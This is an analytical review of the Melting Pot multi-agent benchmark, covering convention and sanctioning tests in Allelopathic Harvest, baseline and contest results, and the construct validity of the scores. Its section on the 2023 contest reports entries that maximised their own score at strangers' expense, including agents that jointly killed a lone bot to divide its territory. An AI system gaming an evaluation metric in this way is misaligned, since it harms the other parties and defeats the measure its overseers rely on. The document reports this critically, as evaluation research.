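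Groups settled on a colour more thoroughly when the experimenters disabled the zapping beam, so these agents were probably not using it to uphold the emerging convention. Sanctions could still support a convention, but agents' ability to zap each other is poor evidence that they are enforcing one.

Another experiment by Köster and colleagues is close to the test that visitors later faced in Melting Pot. They trained twelve neural networks and drew the 24 players of each episode from them at random, with repeats, so the balance of tastes changed from one episode to the next. An agent could have gained by working out early in an episode which colour had the most support and planting that colour, but the agents didn't learn to do this. They acquired a convention slowly over many episodes and then kept to it, although their memory could in principle have carried information from earlier in the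 episode.

### Visitors among green planters and red planters

Agapiou and colleagues describe three scenarios for the 2.0 version. In scenario 0, four focal players visit twelve bots that plant green. All four visitors prefer red, but they are outnumbered, and the designers expect them to accept green as the most common colour. In scenario 1, the four visitors also prefer red, but the twelve bots plant red, so the visitors can follow the convention by planting the colour they prefer. In scenario 2, fourteen focal players are the residents, and two bots visit them. Most residents prefer red and some prefer green. Each bot tends to plant either red or green, and the residents are supposed to sanction the bots if they go against the established convention.

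Scenarios 0 and 1 have the same map, rules and visitors' taste, but the residents plant different colors. Comparing them is therefore close to the experiment needed to test whether a newcomer responds to a convention. A policy that always plants green does well in scenario 0 but spoils the red field in scenario 1, while a policy that always plants red has the opposite problem.

The pair is also necessary because the visitors bring their own convention, which nobody chooses for them. The focal population trains with eight players who prefer red and eight who prefer green, but it might settle on either colour, or even on blue. Vinitsky and colleagues found that groups of their norm-learning agents sometimes settled on blue in this same three-colour game, although no player prefers it. Köster and colleagues found that making one berry colour brighter was enough to decide which colour four equal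 groups adopted. If a focal population happens to have settled on green, it already shares the residents' convention in scenario 0, so a good score there is little evidence of adaptation. To notice this, a researcher would need the population's score in scenario 1 or a record of what it planted in training.

Scenario 1 may not contain a convention by Köster et al.'s measure. Agapiou and colleagues don't say which berries the bots prefer. If the bots prefer red too, all sixteen players are planting their favourite colour, and we would expect an all-red field from their preferences alone.

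### Do the residents punish deviant planting?

Scenario 0 contains something like a norm if the green planters zap visitors who plant red, and at most a convention if they don't. Agapiou and colleagues write that they selected the bots from a wider set for their tendency to plant a particular colour, but they don't mention how the bots use the zapping beam or whether enforcement affected the selection.

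The bots are ordinary trained agents without a scripted rule, and they probably zap sometimes because, as in Clean Up, zapping a rival is one way to get to the food first. Vinitsky and colleagues compared agents that have a built-in motive to punish what the group disapproves of with plain agents that use nearly the same learning algorithm as the scenario's bots. The two kinds zapped about equally often in this game, but the agents with the built-in motive got better results because they directed their zaps differently. Counting zaps alone in scenario 0 therefore wouldn't show whether the residents enforce their convention.

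A plain agent also has little reason to learn to punish the wrong colour. Punishing takes up the agent's own time, while everyone who eats green berries shares the benefit if a red planter gives up. Zapping someone who is about to take a berry, by contrast, benefits the zapper directly.

Vinitsky and colleagues use a measure that would help here. They estimate how likely players are to be zapped when displaying each colour, then compare the dominant colour with the colour of recent free riders and with the second most common colour. If the green planters zap red players more than green ones, even after allowing for how often each comes within range, they are at least acting as if red planting were an offence. The difference could still have another cause, because red players may spend more time near berries that the residents want. A cleaner test would be to change only the colour a visitor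 displays and see whether the residents treat it differently.

Other designs remove the doubt by scripting how residents respond. In the farming community of *Normative Modules* (2024), residents follow hard-coded policies and explicitly criticise newcomers for their choice of crop.

### How four policies would fare

It is still possible to work out what scenarios 0 and 1 can reveal. Suppose the four visitors all follow one of these policies:

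- They always plant red.
- They never plant, and eat whatever ripens.
- They plant whatever colour most of the others are planting.
- They infer from the residents' planting and punishments what the group permits, and comply.

The table shows each visitor's points per episode, assuming as before that shares are equal and the field has already settled. The additional assumptions are that the residents can finish a monoculture without help and that nobody zaps anyone.

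| Visitors' policy | Scenario 0: residents plant green | Scenario 1: residents plant red |
|---|---|---|
| Always plant red | 52 | 151 |
| Never plant | 76 | 151 |
| Copy the majority | 76 | 151 |
| Infer the norm | 76 | 151 |

Scenario 1 doesn't separate the four policies. Scenario 0 separates only the stubborn red planters from the other three, which tie. A low score in scenario 0 and a high score in scenario 1 therefore suggest that the visitors kept planting red where they should have stopped. High scores in both are much less informative, because a visitor can get them without planting anything or looking at another player.

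In practice, visitors who never plant may even get slightly more reward than those who do, because they have more time to eat. This depends on the residents planting enough by themselves. If they stop when the field is only 58 per cent green, as Köster and colleagues' populations tended to, visitors who plant green could raise everyone's reward.

Agents may also learn this lazy policy more readily than the payoffs justify. If a player who prefers red turns one blue plant red at the start of an episode, it gains about 0.15 points over 2,000 steps, provided nobody undoes the change. A step spent looking for berries in the same mixed field is worth only about 0.017 points. But the agents of Agapiou and colleagues discount future rewards by 1 per cent per step, which reduces the value of the red plant to about 0.007 points. An agent that discounts this heavily values eating now above planting,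 even though planting would earn it more points over the episode. This rough estimate suggests that some of the free riding in this game comes from impatience rather than from opposed interests.

If the residents punished visitors, the scores in the table would change depending on whom they punished. If they zapped only red planters, the stubborn visitors would do worse still. Each full punishment takes away 10 points, so about five would cancel their 52 points. The other three policies would remain tied, because none of them involves planting red once green is established. But if the residents also zapped white players, visitors who never plant would lose points too, and scenario 0 would begin to separate free riders from visitors who join in the work. Without knowing whether the bots do this, we can't tell whether scenario 0 makes that distinction.

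Even then, visitors who copy the majority and visitors who infer the norm would score the same, since both would plant green. The test could separate them only if the residents' habits differed from their rules. For example, twelve residents might all plant green but punish only players who never plant, regardless of the colour others choose. A visitor that copied them would plant green, but one that had inferred the rule would know that red was allowed and could plant it early in the episode, while that was still worth doing.

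The residents' average reward would add some information. Agapiou and colleagues propose it as a secondary measure of whether newcomers harm the background population they join. In scenario 0, it would fall sharply if the visitors kept planting red. If the residents had left some of the planting undone, it would be a little higher with visitors who help to plant green than with visitors who never plant.

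### When the newcomers are the deviants

Scenario 2 is better at exposing free riders. Fourteen of the sixteen players come from the focal population, so if none of them plants, only the two bots can change the field. The field then stays close to the even mix for much longer, and at that mix players who prefer red can expect about 34 points. A population that never plants can therefore do well in scenario 0 and badly in scenario 2. The first release of Melting Pot had an even more direct test, in which agents played only with copies of themselves. This exposed agents that relied on others to replant.

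Copying the majority doesn't help much here either. There may be no majority to copy at the start, and a population of pure copiers could end up planting whichever colour the two bots plant first. The focal players are themselves the residents, so there is no separate resident population whose norm they could infer. They need to arrive with a convention or form one quickly, and then maintain it.

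The designers intend them to do this by sanctioning. Suppose the residents have established an all-red field and the two bots turn 24 plants green. Residents who prefer red lose about 13 per cent of their available reward, so they have a reason to act, but they can turn the plants red again instead of zapping the bots. Recolouring takes one successful shot per plant. Keeping a single bot out of play for a whole episode would take about 80 hits, even if the two hits of each punishment were spaced to waste as much of its time as possible. Zapping would be better if it taught the bots to stop, but there is as little reason to expect that here as with the free riders in Clean Up.

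A group that repairs the field could therefore score as well as one that punishes deviants, or better, and a researcher couldn't tell the two apart from the focal players' average reward. In some episodes there may be nothing to punish, because the bots plant the colour that the residents already favour. To find out whether the residents enforce a convention, a researcher would have to record whom they zap and what those players had planted, then check whether the pattern reverses when the other colour is the established one.

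## What trained agents scored, from the first baselines to the 2023 contest

Researchers who use Melting Pot mostly publish the focal players' average reward, without the records of planting and zapping that would show how a population earned it. These scores can still show whether agents that learned a game among themselves can play it with strangers at all. The first agents DeepMind tested varied greatly in this ability from game to game.

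### The first baselines

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on the first release in 2021, and Agapiou and colleagues tested updated versions on the larger second release. The simplest is an actor-critic method. The network's actor chooses actions, and its critic estimates how much reward will follow. When an action earns more reward than the critic estimated, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. The 2021 version was A3C, and the version in the second release was ACB (Actor-Critic Baseline).

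V-MPO had already done very well on single-player benchmarks. It moves the policy towards the actions that worked best in recent play, but limits how much one update can change it.

OPRE, short for "options as responses", is the only one of these algorithms designed for games with several players. It learns a set of options (16 in the second release), which are different ways of responding to what the other players are doing. During training, the critic also receives the other players' observations, and the actor learns to pick the same options as the critic using only its own. If this works, the agent can choose a suitable response to an unfamiliar player based on what it has seen so far. This makes OPRE the closest of the baselines to an agent that recognises how its co-players behave.

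For the second release, Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on every substrate, with $10^9$ steps per agent, or a million episodes if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues had used only one training run per substrate. A single run is weak evidence in a game like Allelopathic Harvest, where populations can settle on different colours in training. Three runs are better but still give only a rough idea of how much results vary by chance.

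In 2021, V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. The three were about equal in games of mixed interests, and V-MPO pulled ahead in competitive ones. In the second release the order was ACB, V-MPO, OPRE, so the simplest algorithm moved from last place to first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main cause of the change was PopArt, a component that rescales an agent's reward estimates so that the same settings work in games with very large and very small rewards. Only V-MPO had it in 2021, but all three algorithms had it in the second release. If they are right, the first ranking reflected how well the agents handled different reward scales more than how well they handled unfamiliar co-players.

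OPRE's fall to last place is weak evidence against the idea behind it, because the fall has several possible explanations. PopArt may have helped ACB more, the new scenarios may have suited OPRE less, and the computing set-up had changed. OPRE's critic also averaged its information about all the other players, which may make it hard to tell one free rider among six cleaners from seven players who each clean a little less. Agapiou and colleagues didn't tune any of the algorithms carefully, and they ask readers to treat the scores as a rough guide to off-the-shelf methods.

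In several games, the agents barely generalised, with scores close to a random agent's in Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors (the rock-paper-scissors game) and capture the flag. The 2021 cooking result had little to do with unfamiliar co-players, because no agent learned to cook even with its training partners. In one cooking scenario of the second release, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of bots that knew how to cook, while the trained agents obstructed them.

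The published scores have the opposite problem in Coins, where they make every trained agent look good. They run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, and the random agent does far worse than the trained ones. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

### Selfish and reward-sharing agents

DeepMind's researchers also trained "prosocial" versions of their agents, which received the group's average reward instead of their own. Overall, these did worse with unfamiliar co-players than the selfish versions. Shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and it can reinforce idling while others work.

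Clean Up was an exception, since only prosocial agents learned policies clearly better than random in both releases. This is unsurprising because a prosocial agent receives the average reward of all seven players. It gains a seventh of a point whenever anyone eats an apple, so it has a reason to clean. In the second release, prosocial agents also scored higher in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest.

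The two releases had different results for Stag Hunt, a game in which hunting a stag gives the highest reward but only if the partner hunts it too, while hunting a hare is safe. Prosocial agents did best in the second release. In the 2021 release, two of the three prosocial algorithms did as well as their selfish counterparts in training but scored close to random among strangers. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them. Agents trained in a population where everyone cooperates get no practice dealing with defectors and have no reason to learn how to sanction them.

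Leibo and colleagues also measured the residents' reward in scenarios where residents outnumbered visitors. On average, residents earned more when the visitors were prosocial, except in the cooking and chemistry games, where the prosocial agents hadn't learned the task well enough to be useful partners. Selfish populations still did better overall on the main score.

### Training against stored past policies

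An agent that trains only with partners learning at the same pace meets a narrow range of behaviour. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tried to widen that range by letting agents play alongside earlier versions of themselves. Its method, ranked policy memory, saves copies of the agents' policies throughout training and sorts them into bins by how much reward they earned.

At the start of some training episodes, the program replaces every agent's policy with one from the memory. It first draws a bin for each agent at random, then draws a policy from that bin. Beginner policies may therefore play with expert ones, and the current policy learns from these episodes.

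The bins are there because the memory fills up with poor players. In Stag Hunt, it held more than 600 policies with low returns by the end of training, so drawing from the whole memory at random would mostly have produced poor players. In Pure Coordination, where players score only if they choose the same colour, agents trained with the bins averaged 0.76 in the test scenario, compared with 0.22 without them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the difference was small, 10.56 against 9.78.

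Qiu and colleagues report that their method improved scores by up to about 402 per cent on average over MAPPO, the multi-agent algorithm they built it on. The abstract of the conference version, Qiu's *RPM* (2023), gives 818 per cent. Such percentages are hard to interpret when the baseline scores very little. For example, a score of 0.5 points is a 400 per cent improvement over a score of 0.1. Most of the rival methods did poorly in three of the six scenarios.

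The test was also small. Qiu and colleagues trained on six substrates, for a fifth as long as DeepMind's baselines, and used one test scenario from each. In the Stag Hunt scenario, one focal player visits seven bots that always hunt the stag, and it does best by hunting the stag too. An agent that hunts the stag whoever it is with would score the same as one that worked out what the bots were doing. Adding a scenario with seven hare hunters would have distinguished the two agents.

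Bin width is another concern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the widest bins that Qiu and colleagues tried reduced the score from 10.56 to 4.24, and they write that finding the right width takes several attempts. They compared widths on the test scenarios. If they also chose the width that way, some of the improvement comes from fitting the method to the test.

Past selves offer limited variety for learning norms because they differ from the current agents mainly in skill. If a population has planted red since early in training, its stored past selves will mostly be good and bad red planters, and practising with them doesn't prepare an agent for a group where everyone plants green.

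### The 2023 contest

The largest test of Melting Pot agents from outside DeepMind was a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. AIcrowd, which hosted it, lists researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind as organisers. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part.

Teams had to submit a population for each of four substrates, which were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and Territory: Rooms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players gather resources that stand for cooperating or defecting, then fire a beam at another player to trigger an encounter, with payoffs that depend on what each is carrying. Defecting earns a player more in any one encounter, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from walls they claim by painting. They can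 also break through walls and permanently remove other players.

Trivedi and colleagues ran the contest in three phases. An entry beat the best baseline if its score was above 1.0.

| Phase | Scenarios | What teams learned about the bots | Episodes per submission | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Full details and code | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | Their own scores only | 20 | 23 | 8 |
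| Final | All 51 held-out | Nothing new before scoring | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The public set contained nine scenarios for Clean Up, six for the Prisoner's Dilemma, four for Territory and three for Allelopathic Harvest. The organisers drew the practice scenarios at random, three from each substrate. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and its best score counted.

The organisers describe the contest as a test of zero-shot generalisation, meaning that agents meet new co-players without any further training on them. This holds for the last phase in a narrow sense, because no network learned during the final episodes. But for ten days, teams had received scores on almost a quarter of the final scenarios and could change their agents in response. At the development phase's rate of two submissions a day, a team could have tried 20 versions. The designers were therefore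 learning about the co-players through trial and error. If a change to a cleaning rule raised the practice score, for example, the team would keep it without knowing what the bots were doing.

It is unclear how much this helped. Teams could learn much less from scores than from code, and they got no feedback on 39 of the final scenarios. Ranking the teams on those 39 alone would be a cleaner test. The final scenarios also resembled the public ones, whose bots the teams could study in full. Agapiou and colleagues, by contrast, set up their baselines without using the agents' scores with unfamiliar co-players. The eight teams that beat the best baseline therefore had help that the baselines lacked, which probably explains part of their lead.

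The ranking was fairly stable. The confidence intervals of the teams' scores overlapped very little, and the order stayed the same when the organisers dropped the best and worst quarters of the runs, although the gaps shrank.

### Hand-written policies that recognised their own side

Marlshmallows, the team whose hand-written Clean Up players line up at the west wall, scored highest. The team wrote a separate program for each game and improved the programs by watching how they performed. Trivedi and colleagues think that this worked because the games have simple rules, and that trained agents might have the advantage in games that are harder to understand.

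The programs had to identify which players were on their side. The contest rules let agents communicate only through visible actions in the game, so Marlshmallows used those as signals. In Territory, its focal players begin with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. A neighbour that doesn't perform the routine must be a bot. Later, when two players see each other for the first time, each fires the same beam as a greeting. Focal players have no other use for the beam at that stage, and there are only eight other players to greet, so anyone who fires it more than eight times is also a bot.

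Once its players have identified a bot, they treat the squares the bot can zap as obstacles and approach it while its beam is recharging. From step 70, they break through walls to take territory that is unclaimed or claimed by bots.

Another hand-written entry, by the team monkey_king, divided the work in Clean Up by headcount. Its players had 30 steps to line up beside the river, and their roles then depended on how many had arrived. With two in line, one ate and the other cleaned when apples ran short. With three, one cleaned and two ate. With four or more, one always cleaned, another cleaned when needed, and the rest ate. The contest was supposed to test whether a population could cope without knowing how many of its members would be present, but these players could find out within 30 steps by counting the line.

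This kind of recognition lets an agent tell teammates from strangers, but not learn anything about the strangers' customs. It also works only because all focal players run the same program. An agent placed alone among strangers would have to watch how they behave.

Monkey_king's players responded to what others did in some games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they began by cooperating and switched to defecting after the other player defected repeatedly. In Territory, they repainted the walls of anyone who painted theirs. The programmers chose these retaliation rules before the game, and the rules apply to any stranger in the same way.

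### The learned entries, and a colour chosen in advance

Most entries built on a standard reinforcement learning agent that the organisers supplied. To reduce the compute needed for training, the organisers also shrank agents' observations from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11, or one pixel per map square, and found no significant loss in performance.

Several of the best learned entries got their results by changing the agents' rewards. In Clean Up, the team Tess-v1 recorded who had cleaned in the last ten steps and rewarded those players whenever anyone ate an apple. MeltingTeam rewarded agents for each patch of dirt they removed, but less than for eating an apple, so that they wouldn't treat cleaning as the goal. It also gave every agent the group's average reward, as DeepMind's researchers had done with their prosocial agents.

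MeltingTeam also tried training with the bots from the public scenarios. This slowed training and helped little, so the team left it out of the final version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its members thought the ideal agent would cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else. They couldn't get an agent to tell the two groups apart from the image, so they trained one that always cooperated. The team rookie had similar aims, and planned for its players in Allelopathic Harvest to recognise one another by turning blue. It discovered on the last day that its software had swapped red and blue, and did badly in that game.

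In Allelopathic Harvest, Marlshmallows, monkey_king, Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam all chose a berry colour before the game began, according to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, although this is where one would most expect an entry to look for the local convention. Three chose red, and Marlshmallows submitted one version for red and another for green. Monkey_king's players planted red even when they preferred green berries. MeltingTeam considered rewarding its agents for planting whichever colour was most common, but ran out of time.

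Players like these can't adapt to a different convention. In a field where the residents plant green, the red version of Marlshmallows' program eats any ripe berry it can find, turns other plants red when it finds none, and zaps green players who come within range, punishing them for following their own custom. By the rough estimate given earlier, visitors who keep planting red earn 52 points when they could have earned 76. A team can make up this loss if its chosen colour does well in enough other scenarios, and averaging over four games makes it even harder to see.

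Tess-v1 rewarded agents for planting red and for removing players who planted other colours, with a small penalty for removing a red planter. The designers had therefore chosen a norm and written it, along with a sanction, into the rewards. When the agents trained mostly among themselves, everyone soon planted red, which left nobody to punish, and the agents unlearned punishment. The team solved this by training four learning agents alongside twelve that acted at random. The same problem could affect any population that learns a norm by playing with itself, because its members get less practice at enforcement as compliance improves.

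### Winning at the strangers' expense

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, by which they meant the total reward of all players. But they ranked teams by the focal players' reward alone. They had tried to pick scenarios in which an agent could do well for both itself and others. Even in those scenarios, a team could still find a policy that got a higher reward for the focal players but harmed the others.

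Several teams seem to have found a way to score well at the bots' expense. Entries with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, especially when the policies were hand-written. Part of this comes from the games themselves, since a bot can't have a wall that a focal player has claimed. But some of it is harder to excuse. In one of the videos the organisers watched of the top 12 entries, two focal players share a territory game with a single bot. They work together to kill it, then divide the territory.

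This is good play by the contest's measure. The two players coordinate well, avoid fighting each other, and end up with more walls than they would have with a neighbour. If the score had included the stranger's reward, the killing would have counted against them.

Results also varied across games, with the top two teams doing extremely well in a few substrates and very badly in others. Of the eight entries whose abilities the organisers analysed, the winner was the weakest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its players preferred red resources, which represent defection in monkey_king's description of the game. A team that finished near the bottom of the top 12 was the best of the eight at Allelopathic Harvest. A population can therefore rank above another that copes better with other players' planting habits.

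Trivedi and colleagues conclude that hand-written policies overfitted to the focal players' reward more than trained ones did. The organisers had assumed that reinforcement learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and hadn't planned for programmers who would. They also conclude that the final scenarios may have been too much like the public ones, and that they should have ranked entries separately on each substrate so that no team could win by excelling in only a few. They would also have used several measures of social welfare instead of one score.

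These changes would probably discourage agents from killing strangers, but they wouldn't require them to work out the local convention. An entry that recognises its teammates, leaves the bots alone and always plants red would still score fairly well under all of them. The organisers planned their next contest for language-model agents in Concordia, a different simulator.

### A language model that guesses strategies

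Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, took nearly the opposite approach to the hand-written entries and built an agent designed mainly to work out the other players' strategies. It uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and receives the game as text rather than pixels. When the agent meets a player, the model writes a guess about that player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses it to predict the player's next move.

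Each guess has a value $V$ that changes after every prediction:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V),$$

where $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent trusts a guess once $V$ reaches 0.7. If a guess starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.76, which is enough. A single mistake then drops it to 0.23, and the agent goes back to considering alternatives. It can therefore notice when another player changes strategy in the middle of an episode, which some of the bots do.

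Cross and colleagues tested the agent on 30 scenarios from four substrates, with five episodes in each. It outscored the trained baselines and other language-model agents in every scenario of Collaborative Cooking and two-player rock-paper-scissors. In an eight-player version of the latter, it scored best in six of eight scenarios. OPRE had scored near zero throughout the two-player version, although its designers developed it for an earlier form of that game.

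In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, however, OPRE had the highest overall score. Cross and colleagues found that their agent often identified its partner's strategy correctly but moved less efficiently than OPRE, walking too far to collect resources. They also point out that an agent can earn a lot in this game without identifying its partner, by following a fixed strategy such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move.

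In the same game, the language-model agent did something close to sanctioning. Two of the scenarios have bots that start by defecting but can change. The agent defected in return until they began to cooperate, then cooperated and forgave occasional lapses. As with the bots in Coins, the agent could not have been upholding a group's rule, because no group was involved.

These results aren't directly comparable with the baselines. DeepMind's agents had to learn each game's rules from pixels and rewards, over up to a billion steps. The language-model agent got the rules in its prompt and a hand-written route planner to carry out its plans, and it needed no practice. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the bots, which DeepMind has published since 2021. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do with the same set-up.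 The choice of games is a more lasting limitation for the study of norms. The games didn't include Clean Up or Allelopathic Harvest, and most of the scenarios test whether an agent can predict what a particular opponent or partner will do next, not whether it can work out what a group permits.

### Which part of the test researchers report

Some papers use Melting Pot's games but don't test agents with strangers. In *CoDreamer*, Toledo and Prorok (2024) trained agents that build a model of their world and exchange messages about it. They used four substrates, gave every agent the sum of all agents' rewards, and measured how well the agents did with their own training partners. In a quarter of the runs, the agents came close to the maximum normalised score. Testing agents with their training partners is a reasonable way to study cooperation within a team, and Toledo and Prorok state that they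 excluded the test scenarios, whose bots couldn't have sent the agents any messages. But they also call their four substrates "scenarios", so a reader who skims the results could mistake a training score for a score among strangers.

The studies differ widely in how much of the suite they cover.

| Study | Substrates | Test scenarios | Includes Clean Up or Allelopathic Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
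| Leibo and colleagues | 21 | About 85 | Both |
| Agapiou and colleagues | Over 50 | Over 250 | Both |
| Qiu and colleagues | 6 | 6 | Clean Up |
| Trivedi and colleagues | 4 | 51 held-out | Both |
| Cross and colleagues | 4 | 30 | Neither |
| Toledo and Prorok | 4 | None | Neither |

Claims about what a score means can also become stronger from one paper to the next. Leibo and colleagues marked which social concepts each substrate might involve, such as reciprocity and following conventions, and warned that this was only a rough guide. Qiu and colleagues give a similar list for their six games but write that an agent that performs well in them shows these properties. For Clean Up, their list includes following conventions and sharing resources fairly. A good score in a single Clean Up scenario can't establish both, and in the scenario with altruists, a visitor could score well by eating for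 the whole episode.

Agapiou and colleagues published standard evaluation scripts with the second release so that others could combine results from different papers, which works only if the papers run the same scenarios. Qiu and colleagues tested an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, while Cross and colleagues tested the two-player version, and none of their other games overlap, so comparing their results can't show whether an agent prepares better for unfamiliar co-players by practising with past versions of itself or by guessing other players' strategies.

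## Whether the scores measure norm adaptation

Trivedi and colleagues argue that a population does well in Melting Pot when its members are good at cooperating with one another and with strangers, and that Melting Pot therefore measures cooperative intelligence. This doesn't follow, because even if good cooperators get high scores, other kinds of agent may get them too. The hand-written programs that won the contest are an obvious candidate. Similarly, a high score doesn't show that an agent can adapt to norms. Psychologists have long worked on this problem, because they can't directly observe most of what they test for, such as anxiety or intelligence.

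### Kinds of evidence

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone can use that correlation without interpreting it. But if a psychologist claims the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat at the same news. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and hardly at all with their social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

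An agent could earn the same reward without adapting to norms, through a robust habit, a response to payoffs, or copying the majority. Four kinds of evidence can help rule out these explanations. Content evidence shows that the tasks in a test cover the ability in question. A driving test in an empty car park would lack this evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence is the absence of strong correlations with unrelated abilities. Predictive evidence is a correlation between the scores and something outside the test that the ability should affect. For example, driving test results might correlate with later accidents.

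Researchers traditionally treated types of validity as separate and able to substitute for one another. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called this view fragmented and incomplete, especially because it left out the social consequences of using the scores. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, group the different kinds of evidence for validity under construct validity, which they treat as a matter of degree.

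Makers of AI benchmarks often skip this work. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half used a contested definition of the ability they tested or didn't define it, and slightly under half gave no argument or data to support their validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The organisers of the Melting Pot contest did define cooperative intelligence and publish confidence intervals. But narrow intervals only show that a team would get nearly the same score again, which can be true even if the test measures the wrong thing.

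### How much evidence Melting Pot has

A test of normative competence should include residents who sanction, because a newcomer can't detect or interpret sanctions that never happen. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists the 22 public scenarios. Focal players are visitors in 12 of them, but only three of those descriptions, all for the Prisoner's Dilemma, mention residents who retaliate against a particular act. A "hair-trigger" bot cooperates until another player defects on it once, then defects in all its later encounters. Other bots wait for a second or third defection.

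These bots do respond to violations, but their responses are hard to learn from. A visitor that defects once on a hair-trigger bot loses that bot's cooperation for the rest of the episode, so it can only use the lesson on other bots. According to the descriptions, the bot also defects on players who never defected on it. A player who met it later would have trouble working out what rule it was enforcing, or whether it was enforcing one.

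Convergent evidence would require giving the same agents another test of norm learning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) makes this kind of comparison across 56 benchmarks, using models' scores on individual items. The comparison is harder with the contest entries because teams built them for four particular games, but researchers could still compare games within Melting Pot. If an entry follows conventions well in Allelopathic Harvest, we would expect it to follow them fairly well in Clean Up too, though the top two teams' uneven results across games aren't encouraging.

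Agreement between games would also need careful interpretation. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two measures may agree because they share a flaw. For example, two scores for the risk of reoffending may agree because both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Scores from two games could similarly agree because both games reward free riding on helpful bots.

The discriminant evidence looks worse. A measure of norm adaptation shouldn't depend heavily on how well an agent navigates a map or handles large rewards. Yet a component for rescaling reward estimates probably changed the ranking of DeepMind's baselines, and the winning programs benefited from an efficient route-finding algorithm.

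Cronbach and Meehl also recommend comparing groups that ought to differ. The makers of a scale of attitudes towards the church, for example, compared churchgoers with people who didn't go. If the two groups had scored alike, that would have cast serious doubt on the scale. For Melting Pot, the natural comparison is between agents that can adapt to a local convention and agents that can't. The programs that came first overall belong to the second group in Allelopathic Harvest, because they plant a preset colour. This isn't decisive, since the overall score averages four games and nobody has identified an entry that clearly belongs to the first group. But a good test of norm adaptation should at least have put these programs at a disadvantage.

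The contest also provides no evidence of predictive validity. Melting Pot scores would have to predict something other than more Melting Pot scores, such as whether people who play with the agents object to their conduct. A statistical model that learns from some episodes and predicts the scores in others is making what Jacobs and Wallach call out-of-sample predictions, which they distinguish from predictive validity.

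### From sixteen demands to seven abilities

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the social abilities behind the contest scores by fitting a separate model to each of 26 entries. The team included Joel Leibo of DeepMind and Rakshit Trivedi of MIT, who had helped create the suite and run the contest, so some of the sharpest criticism of the results comes from insiders.

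Tešić and colleagues' analysis depends on labels from the contest organisers, who had marked each of 16 demands as present or absent in each of the 51 final scenarios. A demand is an ability that the scenario seems to require, such as reciprocity or convention following. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism had identical labels across all the scenarios, so Tešić and colleagues kept only time pressure. Teaching and sanctioning also had the same labels as each other, so they kept only teaching, which left 13 demands.

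They then removed every demand associated with higher scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. Seven demands remained: prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

Most entries played 80 episodes of each scenario, and eight weaker ones played 20. Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 data points per scenario, or 816 in total, for each entry with 80 episodes. They rescaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and fitted a measurement layout, which is a Bayesian model for estimating an agent's abilities from its scores and the demands of each scenario.

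In this model, every entry has an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$, and a single base chance $\rho$ that takes the ability's place when the demand is absent. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be 1 if data point $i$ comes from a scenario with demand $j$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\lambda_{ij} = (1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j, \qquad \Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}.$$

The product $\Lambda_i$ is the expected score. Multiplying the factors means that a serious weakness in one required ability pulls down the whole score. Actual scores $p_i$ scatter around the expected one:

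$$p_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\Lambda_i\nu,\ (1-\Lambda_i)\nu\big),$$

where a larger $\nu$ means less scatter. Before the fitting, every value of an ability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, while the base chance has a prior that favours high values.

Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95. In a scenario with no demands, its expected score is $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$. If the scenario demands convention following and the entry's ability for this is 0.6, one of the seven factors drops from 0.95 to 0.6, and the expected score falls to $0.95^6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.44$. A second demand with an ability of 0.6 would lower it to about 0.28.

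Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as the probability of success when no demands are present, but in their equations that probability is the base chance raised to the seventh power. Small differences in base chance therefore produce proportionally larger differences in expected score. Values of 0.84 and 0.74, near the top and bottom of the range for these entries, correspond to expected scores of about 0.30 and 0.12.

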